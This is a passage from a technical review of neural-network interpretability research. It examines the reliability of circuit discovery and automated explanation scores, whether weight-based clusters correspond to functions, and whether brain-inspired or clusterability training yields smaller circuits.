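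A third measure, loss recovered, tests how much the reconstruction errors affect the network's performance. Researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the network and measure how much of its performance remains. If the network's loss (its average prediction error) is 3.0 normally, 7.0 with the layer ablated and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the dictionary recovers 3.8 of the 4.0 points, or 95%. None of these three measures takes into account what the directions mean, and the results from dictionaries trained on random networks, discussed later, are a reason to interpret them cautiously.

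Automated explanation scores are meant to fill this gap. One language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it. A second model receives the description and has to predict where the feature is active in new text. There are several versions of the second step:

- In simulation, the model predicts the feature's activation on every word, and the score is the correlation with the actual activations.
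- In detection, it sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't.
- In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a passage are ones that activate the feature.
- In purity, it labels passages by whether they contain the described concept, and the score is high if the strongest activations fall on passages that do.

### How repeatable the outcomes are

A modularity score can't predict an outcome that changes each time it is measured. Méloux and colleagues tested how stable circuits are by resampling the input data 100 times and repeating the circuit search on each sample, using GPT-2 and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Small changes in the data or settings often led to very different circuits.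 Part of the cause is the model itself, since an edge's importance varies from input to input even when researchers compute it exactly.

Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested one model on one task, varying the search across choices used in published work. It also found different circuits, but they were more stable than random circuits of the same size (0.27 against 0.42 on its instability index). *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a search method whose circuits are about as faithful as those from a common variant of EAP and vary less across samples of the data. For image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits found with different random seeds. Its method achieves this by leaving out borderline components, and the experiment varied only the seed, so a different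 kind of ablation could still give different circuits.

Circuit size could be a repeatable outcome even when the circuits themselves vary between samples of prompts. For example, two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have a Jaccard index of 0.33 but are the same size. A repeatable size doesn't make the analysis of a circuit trustworthy, though, because another sample of prompts might have led the analyst to a different account of the network.

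The evidence on explanation scores is worse. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features from dictionaries for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the scoring procedure at a time. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

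An ICC of 1 means each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. An ICC near 0 means the differences between features' scores are mostly noise. Sampling error can make the estimate slightly negative. Van der Ben and colleagues regard values below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
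| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw of example passages | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

The random draw is the most worrying, because it is arbitrary and researchers often make only one. When features were scored by simulation, detection or purity, the ten best from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Some of the disagreement between text collections may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, but agreement was also poor between two collections of general web text.

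Procedural choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of dictionary did, for every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% and the type of dictionary for less than 7%. These shares are approximate, and the experiments used only one layer per model and one scorer model.

### Whether dictionary metrics measure interpretability

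A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) looked for a way to check whether a metric measures the right thing without knowing which concepts a network uses. A dictionary entry is polysemantic if it mixes several concepts. Mixing can be efficient when concepts such as "rain" and "umbrella" usually occur together, because one entry for both uses one active direction where separate entries would use two.

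They prove that this creates a trade-off between polysemanticity, the number of active directions and the reconstruction error. If you allow more active directions or more error, the lowest polysemanticity a dictionary can achieve either falls or stays the same. They argue that a good measure of polysemanticity should therefore fall as dictionaries become less sparse and less accurate.

They tested nine metrics from SAEBench, a widely used benchmark, on existing dictionaries for Google's Gemma model. For each metric, they ranked the dictionaries by sparsity and by error, added the two ranks, and computed the rank correlation between this sum and the metric, setting the sign so that +1 is the predicted result. For TopK dictionaries, which fix the number of active directions, the highest correlations were +0.21 for a metric of feature splitting and +0.19 for sparse probing. The correlation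 was −0.68 for the automated explanation score, −0.54 for a test of unlearning, and between −0.15 and +0.18 for the other five metrics. For ReLU dictionaries, all nine correlations were negative, from −0.11 to −0.63.

They also compared pairs in which one dictionary was at least as sparse and as accurate as the other, and better in at least one of these respects. In 89% of these pairs of TopK dictionaries, the better dictionary was less polysemantic by the explanation score, the opposite of the prediction.

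This probably doesn't disqualify the explanation score. The theorem concerns the purest dictionary possible within given limits, but nobody trained these dictionaries to be as pure as possible. A dictionary that is both less sparse and less accurate than another may just be worse, in which case there is no reason to expect its entries to be purer. Mencattini and colleagues present the test as evidence that current evaluations are misaligned, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability. Still, none of the nine metrics clearly tracks the predicted trade-off, so a correlation between modularity and one of them wouldn't show that modular networks have purer features.

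### What noise does to a forecast

Noise in either the modularity score or the outcome makes the link between them look weaker than it is. Suppose each network has a true modularity x and a true interpretability y, but researchers observe X = x + e and Y = y + f, where e and f are random errors unrelated to each other and to the true values. The errors don't change the covariance, so cov(X, Y) = cov(x, y). But they do increase the variances. The reliability of X is the share of its variance that is real, var(x)/var(X), and likewise for Y. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

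observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.3, or about 0.27. The score then appears to explain 7.5% of the variance in the outcome instead of 25%. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the observed correlation would be only about 0.55. A study that finds no correlation with a noisy outcome is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

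The ICC has the same form as a reliability, but the values in the table can't be used directly in this formula because they describe differences between features in one dictionary, and the team needs to know about differences between networks. Averaging over hundreds of features removes much of the noise, and the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But reliability also depends on how much the networks differ. If the true averages of the team's ten networks are all within 0.03 of each other, a shift of that size could change their order. Networks of the same design, trained the same way, are most likely to be this close.

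Averaging repeated measurements makes the outcome more reliable. If one measurement has reliability r, the average of m independent ones has reliability mr / (1 + (m − 1)r). Four measurements would raise the outcome's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation in the example from 0.27 to 0.35. Averaging reduces only errors that vary between repeats, so four draws from an unsuitable text collection would still share its bias. Errors that the modularity score and the outcome have in common can also make their correlation too high. For example, if a score based on activations and a circuit search use the same prompts, the peculiarities of those prompts affect both.

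### What a user of interpretability wants

Most people who use interpretability don't want a small circuit for its own sake. They want to predict what a model will do or to fix it when it goes wrong, which is also the standard of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues set. Barez and colleagues propose measuring both directly:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

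debugging utility = P(error fixed with the explanation) − P(error fixed without it)

One test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the model's behavior on inputs they haven't seen. If they are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, its utility is 15 percentage points. The comparison is needed because an explanation may be persuasive without improving people's predictions. These tests are expensive, and the results depend on who takes part, since an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may be useless to a doctor.

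Scores that are easier to compute don't necessarily track practical use. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries on three language models and compared each dictionary's automated explanation score with how well its features could steer the model's output toward a chosen concept. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.30, so the two measures put a random pair of dictionaries in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most affected the model's predictions, the correlation fell to about zero. Noise probably explains some of this weakness, because language models judged both outcomes. A dictionary that is poor for steering might also have other uses, such as helping someone predict the model's behavior.

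The best measure for the team with ten networks would be the time an analyst needs to reach a given accuracy in predicting a network's behavior. Circuit size at a fixed level of faithfulness is probably the closest automated measure, since it shows how much the analyst has to examine, but it doesn't show whether the analyst can make sense of the edges that remain. The team could have people study the circuits of two or three networks to check whether the smaller ones take less time to understand.

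## Whether clusters found in the weights match functions

Computing a modularity score also sorts the network's neurons into groups. The usual argument for the score assumes that these groups correspond to functions.

### Clusters compared with random groups

Hod and colleagues ran the most direct test. They started from an ideal case in which good performance requires every sub-task, exactly one group of neurons carries out each sub-task, and that group does nothing else. Removing such a group should damage performance, a property they call importance. Its neurons should also respond to related features of the input, which they call coherence. Researchers can measure both automatically, without working out what a group does.

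The study covered networks from small MLPs to image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Hod and colleagues clustered the neurons much as Filan and colleagues had, using 16 clusters for most networks and 32 for the ImageNet ones. They split each cluster by layer, because early and late layers tend to represent different things, and tested the pieces separately. For each piece, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

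They measured a piece's importance by setting all weights into and out of it to zero and recording the drop in accuracy. To measure coherence, they used gradients to create an image that excites the piece's neurons as strongly as possible. The visualization score is the strength of that response. A high score means that a single image can excite the whole piece, which suggests that its neurons detect related things.

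Each piece then has a rank among 20 groups, which becomes a percentile *p*: 0.025 for first place, 0.075 for second, and so on up to 0.975. Hod and colleagues pool the percentiles of a network's *n* pieces into a Fisher statistic:

Fisher statistic = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>) / n

If clusters were no different from random groups, all ranks would be equally likely and the statistic would average 0.98. First place contributes 3.69, a place near the middle about 0.7, and last place 0.03, so a few ranks near the top can outweigh many low ones. If half the pieces came first and half came last, the statistic would be 1.86, even though the average rank would be the same as for random groups.

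For this reason the study also reports an effect measure, the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the result for a piece and μ is the mean result for its random groups. A value of 1 means the typical piece does about as well as a random group. The table shows the results for clusters found in the weights of the whole network.

| Network | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Visualization: Fisher | Visualization: effect |
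|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |

All the Fisher statistics in the table are significantly above 0.98 except the small CNN's 1.10 for visualization. Hod and colleagues also clustered each layer separately, and clustered neurons by the correlations between their activations. Across all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, the Fisher statistic was significant in 19 for importance and in 15 for the visualization score. But the typical cluster was clearly more important than a random group in only 5 of the 20. An unusually large number of clusters are therefore very important to the network, but many others are ordinary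 or unimportant.

The effect measure probably makes the clusters look less important than they are, though. Suppose removing a random group costs 2 points of accuracy on average, removing one piece costs 4 points and removing another costs nothing. The two pieces cost 2 points on average, the same as the random groups, but their effect measures are 1.33 and 0, which average 0.67. So the 0.68 for the CIFAR-10 network may only mean that its clusters vary widely in importance, not that they matter less than random groups on average.

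The clusters didn't correspond to the classes that the networks were trained to recognize. Hod and colleagues ablated each piece and compared the class whose accuracy fell most with the class whose accuracy fell least. Ablating a piece devoted to trucks, for example, should produce a large gap. The Fisher statistic for this gap was significant only for the CIFAR-10 network, at 2.12 for whole-network clusters, and the typical piece in that network still had a smaller gap than a random group. For VGG-16 the statistic was 0.49, so the clusters were less specific to particular classes than random groups. This isn't very surprising, since an edge or a texture is useful for recognizing many classes.

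In a smaller demonstration, Hod and colleagues used a network that had to add two digits shown side by side, so they knew part of the right answer in advance. Almost all the clusters in its first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and the random groups were much less selective. The clustering had recovered a real division in the task, although a simple one based on the position of the inputs.

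The main results are weaker evidence of distinct functions if clusters stand out because their neurons are redundant. Clustering tends to group neurons that are near-copies of one another, and such a group will look coherent and perhaps important without doing a separate job. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy doesn't explain everything. As part of their evidence, they compare CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without dropout and a weight penalty, since training without these should produce fewer copies.

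That comparison is less reassuring than they suggest. For weight-based clusters, the Fisher statistic for importance fell without regularization, from 1.50 to 1.27 for whole-network clusters and from 1.15 to 0.94 for clusters within layers, but the effect measure rose from 0.68 to 1.03 for whole-network clusters. The corresponding table for visualization scores doesn't help, because its entries for the unregularized networks repeat the ablation results, apparently through a copying error.

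The random groups match the clusters in size and layer, but not in connection strength. A group of neurons with large weights may be important simply because removing it deletes more of the network. Drawing random groups with a similar total weight would show how much this matters.

Even a cluster that passes both tests may be hard to understand. Hod and colleagues describe their method as a way to screen for clusters worth investigating, since it doesn't identify what a cluster does or how clusters interact.

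### What a neuron responds to and what it affects

Coherence depends on which inputs excite a neuron, and importance depends on how the output changes when the neuron is removed, so the two can suggest different groupings. Suppose neurons A and B both detect a loop at the top of a handwritten digit, but A raises the network's score for "9" and B raises it for "8". Grouping neurons by their inputs would put A with B, but grouping them by their effects would put A with a neuron that detects the straight tail of a 9.

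Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how often this happens. They trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and varied the kind and strength of regularization. They kept the 249 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy. Within each layer, they computed how similar every pair of neurons was, then grouped the neurons by maximizing Q.

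They used four definitions of similarity, each with and without normalization. Two were based on inputs, and measured whether two neurons' activations vary together across images or whether the neurons are sensitive to the same pixels. The other two were based on outputs, and measured whether changing the neurons moves the network's final scores in similar ways or whether one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other's activity.

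Groupings of the same kind usually agreed well, but input-based and output-based groupings agreed little with each other. Training reduced the difference only slightly compared with 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among output-based groupings existed before training, whereas the agreement among input-based groupings developed during training.

This makes it harder to say what a correct cluster would be. A weight graph combines both kinds of information, because a hidden neuron has edges to the previous layer and to the next one. When the two kinds of grouping disagree, no single division of the neurons can match both. Lange and colleagues didn't cluster weights, so their experiment doesn't show which kind a weight-based cluster would resemble more. MNIST may also be a poor test, since it isn't clear that recognizing digits divides into meaningful sub-tasks.

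Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would lower the modularity score Q, but it raised Q more than any other regularizer they tried, while the number of clusters barely changed. The neurons within a cluster had become near-copies of each other, presumably because a copy can stand in for a neuron that dropout has switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why Filan and colleagues found dropout networks more clusterable. If so, a network's score can rise because it stores the same thing several times, without its functions becoming any more separate. Redundancy might still help an analyst, who could study one neuron per cluster, but that isn't the benefit people usually expect from modularity.

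### How separate the weights have to be

It is unclear what the functions in an ordinary network are, so two groups of researchers built tasks whose parts they knew. In Béna and Goodman's two-module experiment, each module received one digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise, so each module needed only one bit from the other, indicating whether the other's digit was odd or even.

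If *p* is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist, then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives the thresholds most precisely. Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They retrained a narrow output stage to see which digits it could identify from each module. They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best recognized a given digit and checked which module those weights were in. They also tested whether a module's activity stayed similar when only the other module's digit changed.

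Specialization measured by retraining or by activity began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. The measure based on selected weights rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4. With 100 neurons per module, a Q of 0.49 leaves about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between two modules. A network with a Q of 0.35, which sounds quite modular, could have little or no specialization.

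At the 0.49 threshold, only about 1% of a module's connections lead out of it. In the pruned dropout networks of Filan and colleagues, about 70% of the edge weight attached to a typical group led out of it. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on the number of connections between two modules and the second on the total weight of connections among twelve groups. But the gap is too large for the trained networks to count as separated in the way that produced specialization in the toy networks.

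Specialization increased with Q, so the score ranked the toy networks correctly on average, but the relationship was nearly flat over most of the range. An analyst would learn almost nothing about specialization from a rise in Q from 0.2 to 0.35, while a rise from 0.49 to 0.499 could mean a large increase.

Specialization also depended on factors other than Q, so two networks with the same Q could specialize to very different degrees. In the later version of the study, Béna and Goodman found less specialization when the two digits tended to be the same, because each module's digit then carried information about the other's. Specialization also fell when both modules saw both digits. In that case it depended mainly on module size, and the modules specialized once they were too small for either to recognize both digits alone. Specialization changed while a network processed an input, dropping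 as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate.

Béna and Goodman acknowledge that the threshold may be so extreme because the modules need to exchange very little information. A task that needed more communication might shift it.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, studied when modules form during the training of a fully connected network. The network had four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a different nonlinear function of a single input, so the ideal modular solution is four separate channels. Ordinary training didn't find this solution. The network can perform just as well by mixing the inputs in its early layers and unmixing them later, and there are many more ways to do that than to keep them separate.

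Modules appeared when the researchers added noise that grew with each neuron's activation. For a network with one hidden layer, the expected extra error from the noise is

extra error = σ<sup>2</sup> × sum of (outgoing weight)<sup>2</sup> × |activation|<sup>α</sup>

where σ is the strength of the noise and the sum runs over all connections from the hidden neurons to the outputs. If α is 0, the noise doesn't depend on the activation, and the formula reduces to an ordinary L2 penalty on the weights. That penalty stays the same if one rotates the hidden layer so that every neuron mixes several signals, so the network has no reason to keep them apart. With α at 1 or 2 and a nonlinearity similar to ReLU, training produced four clear groups in the weights. A penalty on the same product of squared weights and activations had this effect without any noise.

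The groups also changed with the task. When Qian and colleagues had the task combine two of the inputs before the nonlinear functions, the first layer formed three groups and the later layers formed four. When the task combined them after the functions, the network kept four groups until the last layer and mixed the two signals only there. In this case, an analyst could have inferred the task's structure from the weights.

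This is the clearest case of clusters matching functions, but the match is almost guaranteed once the separation is complete. If a channel connects one input to one output and nothing else reaches it, it has to compute that output's function. Béna and Goodman's results concern networks where some connections remain, as in ordinary networks. Complete separation was also hard to achieve, because the amount of training data needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of independent parts, and stronger noise made the network less accurate. Few practical tasks are known to consist of fully independent parts.

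Qian and colleagues also trained networks without the special noise. These networks learned a perfectly separable task, but their weights showed no modules. A lack of clusters therefore doesn't show that a network's task has no separable parts.

### Functions that no group of neurons carries

An analyst may be able to separate a network's signals even when they are mixed across all its neurons. Saha and colleagues looked for such hidden separation in recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, using the double-dissociation test described earlier. They compared a task that required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that required reporting which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger.

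They first looked for neurons that served one task or the other. Then they looked for subspaces by transforming the activations into new coordinates, assigning some to each task and leaving the rest unassigned. They chose the transformation so that a linear readout could perform each task using only the coordinates assigned to it. To check whether the network used the two subspaces separately, they set one subspace's coordinates to zero at every time step, transformed the activations back, and measured accuracy on both tasks.

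They did this for networks with two nonlinear functions, softplus and tanh. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1.

| Parts ablated | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74% of the neurons specialized in one of the two tasks, and ablating neurons could separate the tasks. In the tanh network, only 30% specialized, and ablating them damaged the other task so much that the index was zero. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the index only to 0.08, so a poor choice of neurons doesn't fully explain the result. Judging this network by its neurons would therefore give a false negative, and a weight-based score could give one too.

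Experiments by Qian and colleagues suggest why the nonlinear function matters. Their penalty produced weaker modules with tanh than with ReLU-like functions. They point out that tanh is almost linear when a neuron's summed input is small, and in a linear network their noise gives no advantage to keeping signals in separate neurons. This may partly explain why the tasks in Saha and colleagues' tanh network were spread across the neurons, although the two studies used different kinds of network and training.

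Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. In Swin-Base, an image model, they tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style. After a linear map, an image's nearest neighbors in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbors in the content subspace did. Without the map, when they could only sort neurons into two groups, the ratio was 1.1. In language models, subspaces also separated grammar from meaning much better than groups of neurons did. These tests are weaker than the ones on recurrent networks because they measure which similarities the subspaces capture, not how removing a subspace affects the network.

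The method can't simply replace a modularity score, because researchers have to specify the two functions in advance. For the recurrent networks, they need to know the tasks and the correct answers. For language models, they need pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different structures, and pairs with the same structure but different meanings. Researchers studying an unfamiliar network usually don't know its functions, and identifying them is much of the work they want to avoid. A flexible enough transformation might also create a separation that the network doesn't use. Saha and colleagues report control experiments to address this, and ablation tests also help.

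### When the modules are built in

Mixture-of-experts language models have modules that don't need to be found, because their experts are separate by design. No weights connect the experts within a layer, and a small component called the router selects which of them process each token (a word or part of a word). If structural separation were enough to produce understandable functions, each expert should have a simple description, such as processing medical text or mathematics.

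In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that experts aren't like this. They studied two open language models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, they used a sparse dictionary to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

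An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in the tested layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in that of OLMoE. An expert devoted to one subject should have all 20 in one cluster, while features assigned at random to 50 equally large clusters would occupy about 16.6. So an expert's features are more closely related than a random selection, but they still cover many unrelated subjects. The true figure for chance is probably lower than 16.6 because real clusters differ in size, which would make the experts look even less coherent.

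Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so one expert can handle several of them with little interference, much as one neuron can represent several features in superposition. The second is that designers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly across experts. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router then has to send tokens on the same subject to different experts. The second explanation may not apply to OLMoE, because its developers trained it on batches of 4 million tokens.

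An analyst can still describe an expert's role, but only as a list. A language model used descriptions of experts in gpt-oss-20b to predict which tokens each expert would process. The explanation score was 0.49 when the descriptions were based on several features and 0.30 when they were based on the tokens most often sent to the expert. Such scores are noisy, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the experts show that a module can have exactly known boundaries and still do many unrelated things.

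### Why this doesn't rank networks

The results of Hod and colleagues are the best evidence that weight-based clusters are meaningful in ordinary image classifiers. But a high Fisher statistic doesn't necessarily mean that a network is easy to interpret, and modularity scores shouldn't be expected to predict the statistic, because it compares a network's clusters only with random groups from the same network. If removing any twenty neurons ruins a network, even highly specialized clusters won't stand out. If another network performs almost as well without twenty random neurons, moderately important clusters will stand out. The second network would get the higher statistic because it is robust to random damage, even though its functions might be no more separate than the first network's.

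Comparing the Fisher statistics with the ImageNet scores of Filan and colleagues gives opposite results depending on how modularity is measured. VGG-16 had a higher statistic for importance than ResNet-18 and a slightly lower n-cut, which indicates more modularity. But ResNet-18 was more modular relative to its shuffled copies, because its n-cut was further below their average. Similarly, VGG-19 had a higher statistic for the visualization score than VGG-16 and a lower n-cut, but VGG-16 was further below its shuffles. With so few networks, all of different architectures, these comparisons are weak evidence either way.

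Béna and Goodman come closer to testing whether Q ranks networks by interpretability, because they varied Q across many networks and measured specialization in each. However, they chose the modules themselves rather than finding them in the weights, and they did not measure circuit size or explanation quality.

Hod and colleagues trained five networks for each of their smaller designs and reported averages. Comparing each network's n-cut with its Fisher statistics within a design would hold the architecture and training method fixed. But with only five networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and it would still concern the importance of clusters, not how well people could interpret the network.

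## Whether networks trained to be modular have smaller circuits

Researchers can test whether training for modularity shrinks circuits by training one network to be modular and another in the ordinary way, then comparing their circuits. Two methods of training for modularity have produced smaller circuits in such comparisons. But both methods also make networks sparser, meaning more of the weights are at or near zero, and sparsity alone could shrink circuits.

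### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark describe the older method in *Seeing is Believing*. In a brain, long connections take up space, use energy and delay signals. The neurons in an ordinary artificial network have no positions, so a connection between any two of them costs the same. Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) gives every neuron a position. In the basic version, each layer is a line of evenly spaced neurons, and the lines are parallel. Training then minimizes

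prediction error + λ × (sum of length × |weight| over all connections + *y* × sum of |bias| over all neurons)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, *y* is the gap between neighboring layers, and a connection's length is *y* plus the sideways distance between its two neurons. If all sideways distances were zero, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty, which drives many weights to zero. The sideways distances make the penalty larger for longer connections. In some experiments the layers were 2 units wide and 0.1 apart, so the penalty per unit of weight was 21 times as large for a connection across the full width as for one between neurons directly opposite each other.

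The third ingredient is swapping the positions of neurons. Gradient descent changes weights gradually, so it can get stuck with a neuron far from the neurons it is strongly connected to. Every 200 steps, the algorithm takes the neurons with the largest total weight in each layer and makes the swap within that layer that most reduces the penalty for each one. A neuron keeps all its connections when it moves, so a swap changes neither the network's function nor its n-cut. Swaps can affect circuits only indirectly, by changing which weights the distance penalty later removes.

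On small problems, these networks are easy to read. In one problem, the first output depended only on inputs 2 and 4 and the second only on inputs 1 and 3, and BIMT split the network into two separate halves. Another network, trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points, ended up with six useful hidden neurons, and Liu and colleagues could write the whole network as a short formula. Performance usually fell only modestly, with accuracy on MNIST dropping from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one formula rose about tenfold.

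However, the modules in the diagrams don't always have separate jobs. One network was trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three parallel modules, but removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which all three modules work on the same problem. An analyst could see the modules at a glance but would still have to study how their outputs combine.

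Liu and colleagues judged most of their networks by looking at such diagrams, and didn't compute a modularity score. They compared how well networks could be pruned on a toy problem with two outputs, x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>4</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> and x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>4</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>. They deleted all parameters below a threshold, varied the threshold, and recorded the error and the number of parameters left. BIMT and a version of it without swaps gave the best results, better than an L1 penalty alone. The distance penalty may therefore help beyond ordinary sparsity training, but the comparison covered only one small problem.

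### A test on handwritten digits

Jatin Nainani's *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested BIMT with an automated circuit search. It compared five ways of training an MLP on MNIST: no penalty, an L1 penalty, L1 with the distance penalty, L1 with swaps, and all three. It searched for circuits for detecting circles and for detecting straight lines.

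Nainani used activation patching to find the circuit for circles, replacing each neuron's activation on a digit without a closed loop, such as a 3, with its activation on a similar digit that has one, such as an 8. The circuit consisted of the neurons in each layer whose replacement activations moved the output closest to the network's output for the 8. For straight lines, Nainani used the digits 9 and 4.

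The logit difference in the table measures how far the circuit's output is from the whole network's, so lower is better. Circuit size is one minus the sparsity that Nainani reports.

| Behavior | Training | Logit difference | Circuit size | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.4% | 93.8 |
| | L1 + distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.8% | 94.3 |
| | L1 + swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 3.7% | 94.8 |
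| | L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 4.5% | 94.3 |
| | No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 13.7% | 95.4 |
| Lines | BIMT | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.6% | 84.5 |
| | L1 + distance | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.9% | 86.5 |
| | L1 + swaps | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 4.2% | 86.9 |
| | L1 only | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.4% | 86.1 |
| | No penalty | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% | 86.5 |

BIMT has the best result in every column, and Nainani concludes that it significantly improves circuit discovery. But most of the improvement over the dense network comes from the L1 penalty alone. For straight lines, L1 alone lowers the logit difference from 7.12 to 1.38. The full method lowers it to 1.33, which differs from the L1 result by well within the margin of error. For circles, L1 alone accounts for about 86% of the reduction in logit difference. It also accounts for about three quarters of the reduction in circuit size for both behaviors.

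The search times add little evidence. Searching the BIMT network was about 2% faster than searching the dense network, which Nainani attributes to a smaller search space. But the search tests every neuron's activation, and all five networks presumably have the same number of neurons, so it's unclear why sparsity would save time. The 2% difference might come from the hardware.

The logit differences are also hard to compare across networks, because they aren't scaled to the size of each network's logits. Penalties on weights tend to make logits smaller, which would lower the difference even if the circuit were no more faithful. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, and BIMT's circuit for circles had an accuracy of 97.04%, compared with 96.08% for the L1 network's circuit.

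Circuit size seems to depend largely on the search settings. The dense network's circuit is the same size for both behaviors, as one would expect if the search keeps a fixed number of neurons per layer and counts every non-zero connection between them. In a sparse network, many of those connections are zero, so the circuit is smaller even if the behavior involves as many neurons. Circuit size therefore mostly reflects how sparse the network is, and Nainani notes that sparse networks give sparser circuits.

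The margins of error come from resampling the images 50 times, with 500 images each time. They don't cover differences between networks trained the same way, because the study trained only one network per method. Those differences could be large. Liu and colleagues found that adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to a network's initial weights led to a noticeably different final network.

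The two rows without the distance penalty give a rough idea of this variation. An L1 penalty doesn't depend on where neurons are, so adding swaps to it should have almost no effect on training, and any difference between "L1 only" and "L1 + swaps" is probably noise. The logit difference is 0.39 lower with swaps for circles and 0.31 higher for lines. Most of the differences among the four sparse networks are no bigger than that, so their ranking by logit difference isn't reliable.

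The evidence that the distance penalty shrinks circuits looks stronger. Networks trained without it have circuits of 3.7% to 4.5%, and networks trained with it have circuits of 1.4% to 1.9%. But adding distances also makes the penalty stronger overall. With the settings that Liu and colleagues used for the addition problem, layers 2 units wide and 0.5 apart, the penalty per unit of weight would average about 1.17 instead of 0.5, so at the same λ it pushes weights toward zero more than twice as hard. A fair comparison would raise λ for the plain L1 network until both networks were equally sparse.

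Nainani measured memory use, training time and inference time, but not a modularity score. The results therefore can't show whether the more modular networks had smaller circuits, even among these five.

### Training on the clusterability measure

Golechha and colleagues trained networks to raise a modularity score itself. Ordinary networks scored little better than chance on their measure C, the share of squared weight that stays inside groups (about 0.6 with two groups, where chance is 0.5), so they added C to the training goal:

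loss = prediction error − λ × C

They fix the groups before training starts, putting neighboring neurons together. The choice of groups hardly matters because the neurons in an untrained layer are interchangeable. Groups chosen by a clustering algorithm gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared during training.

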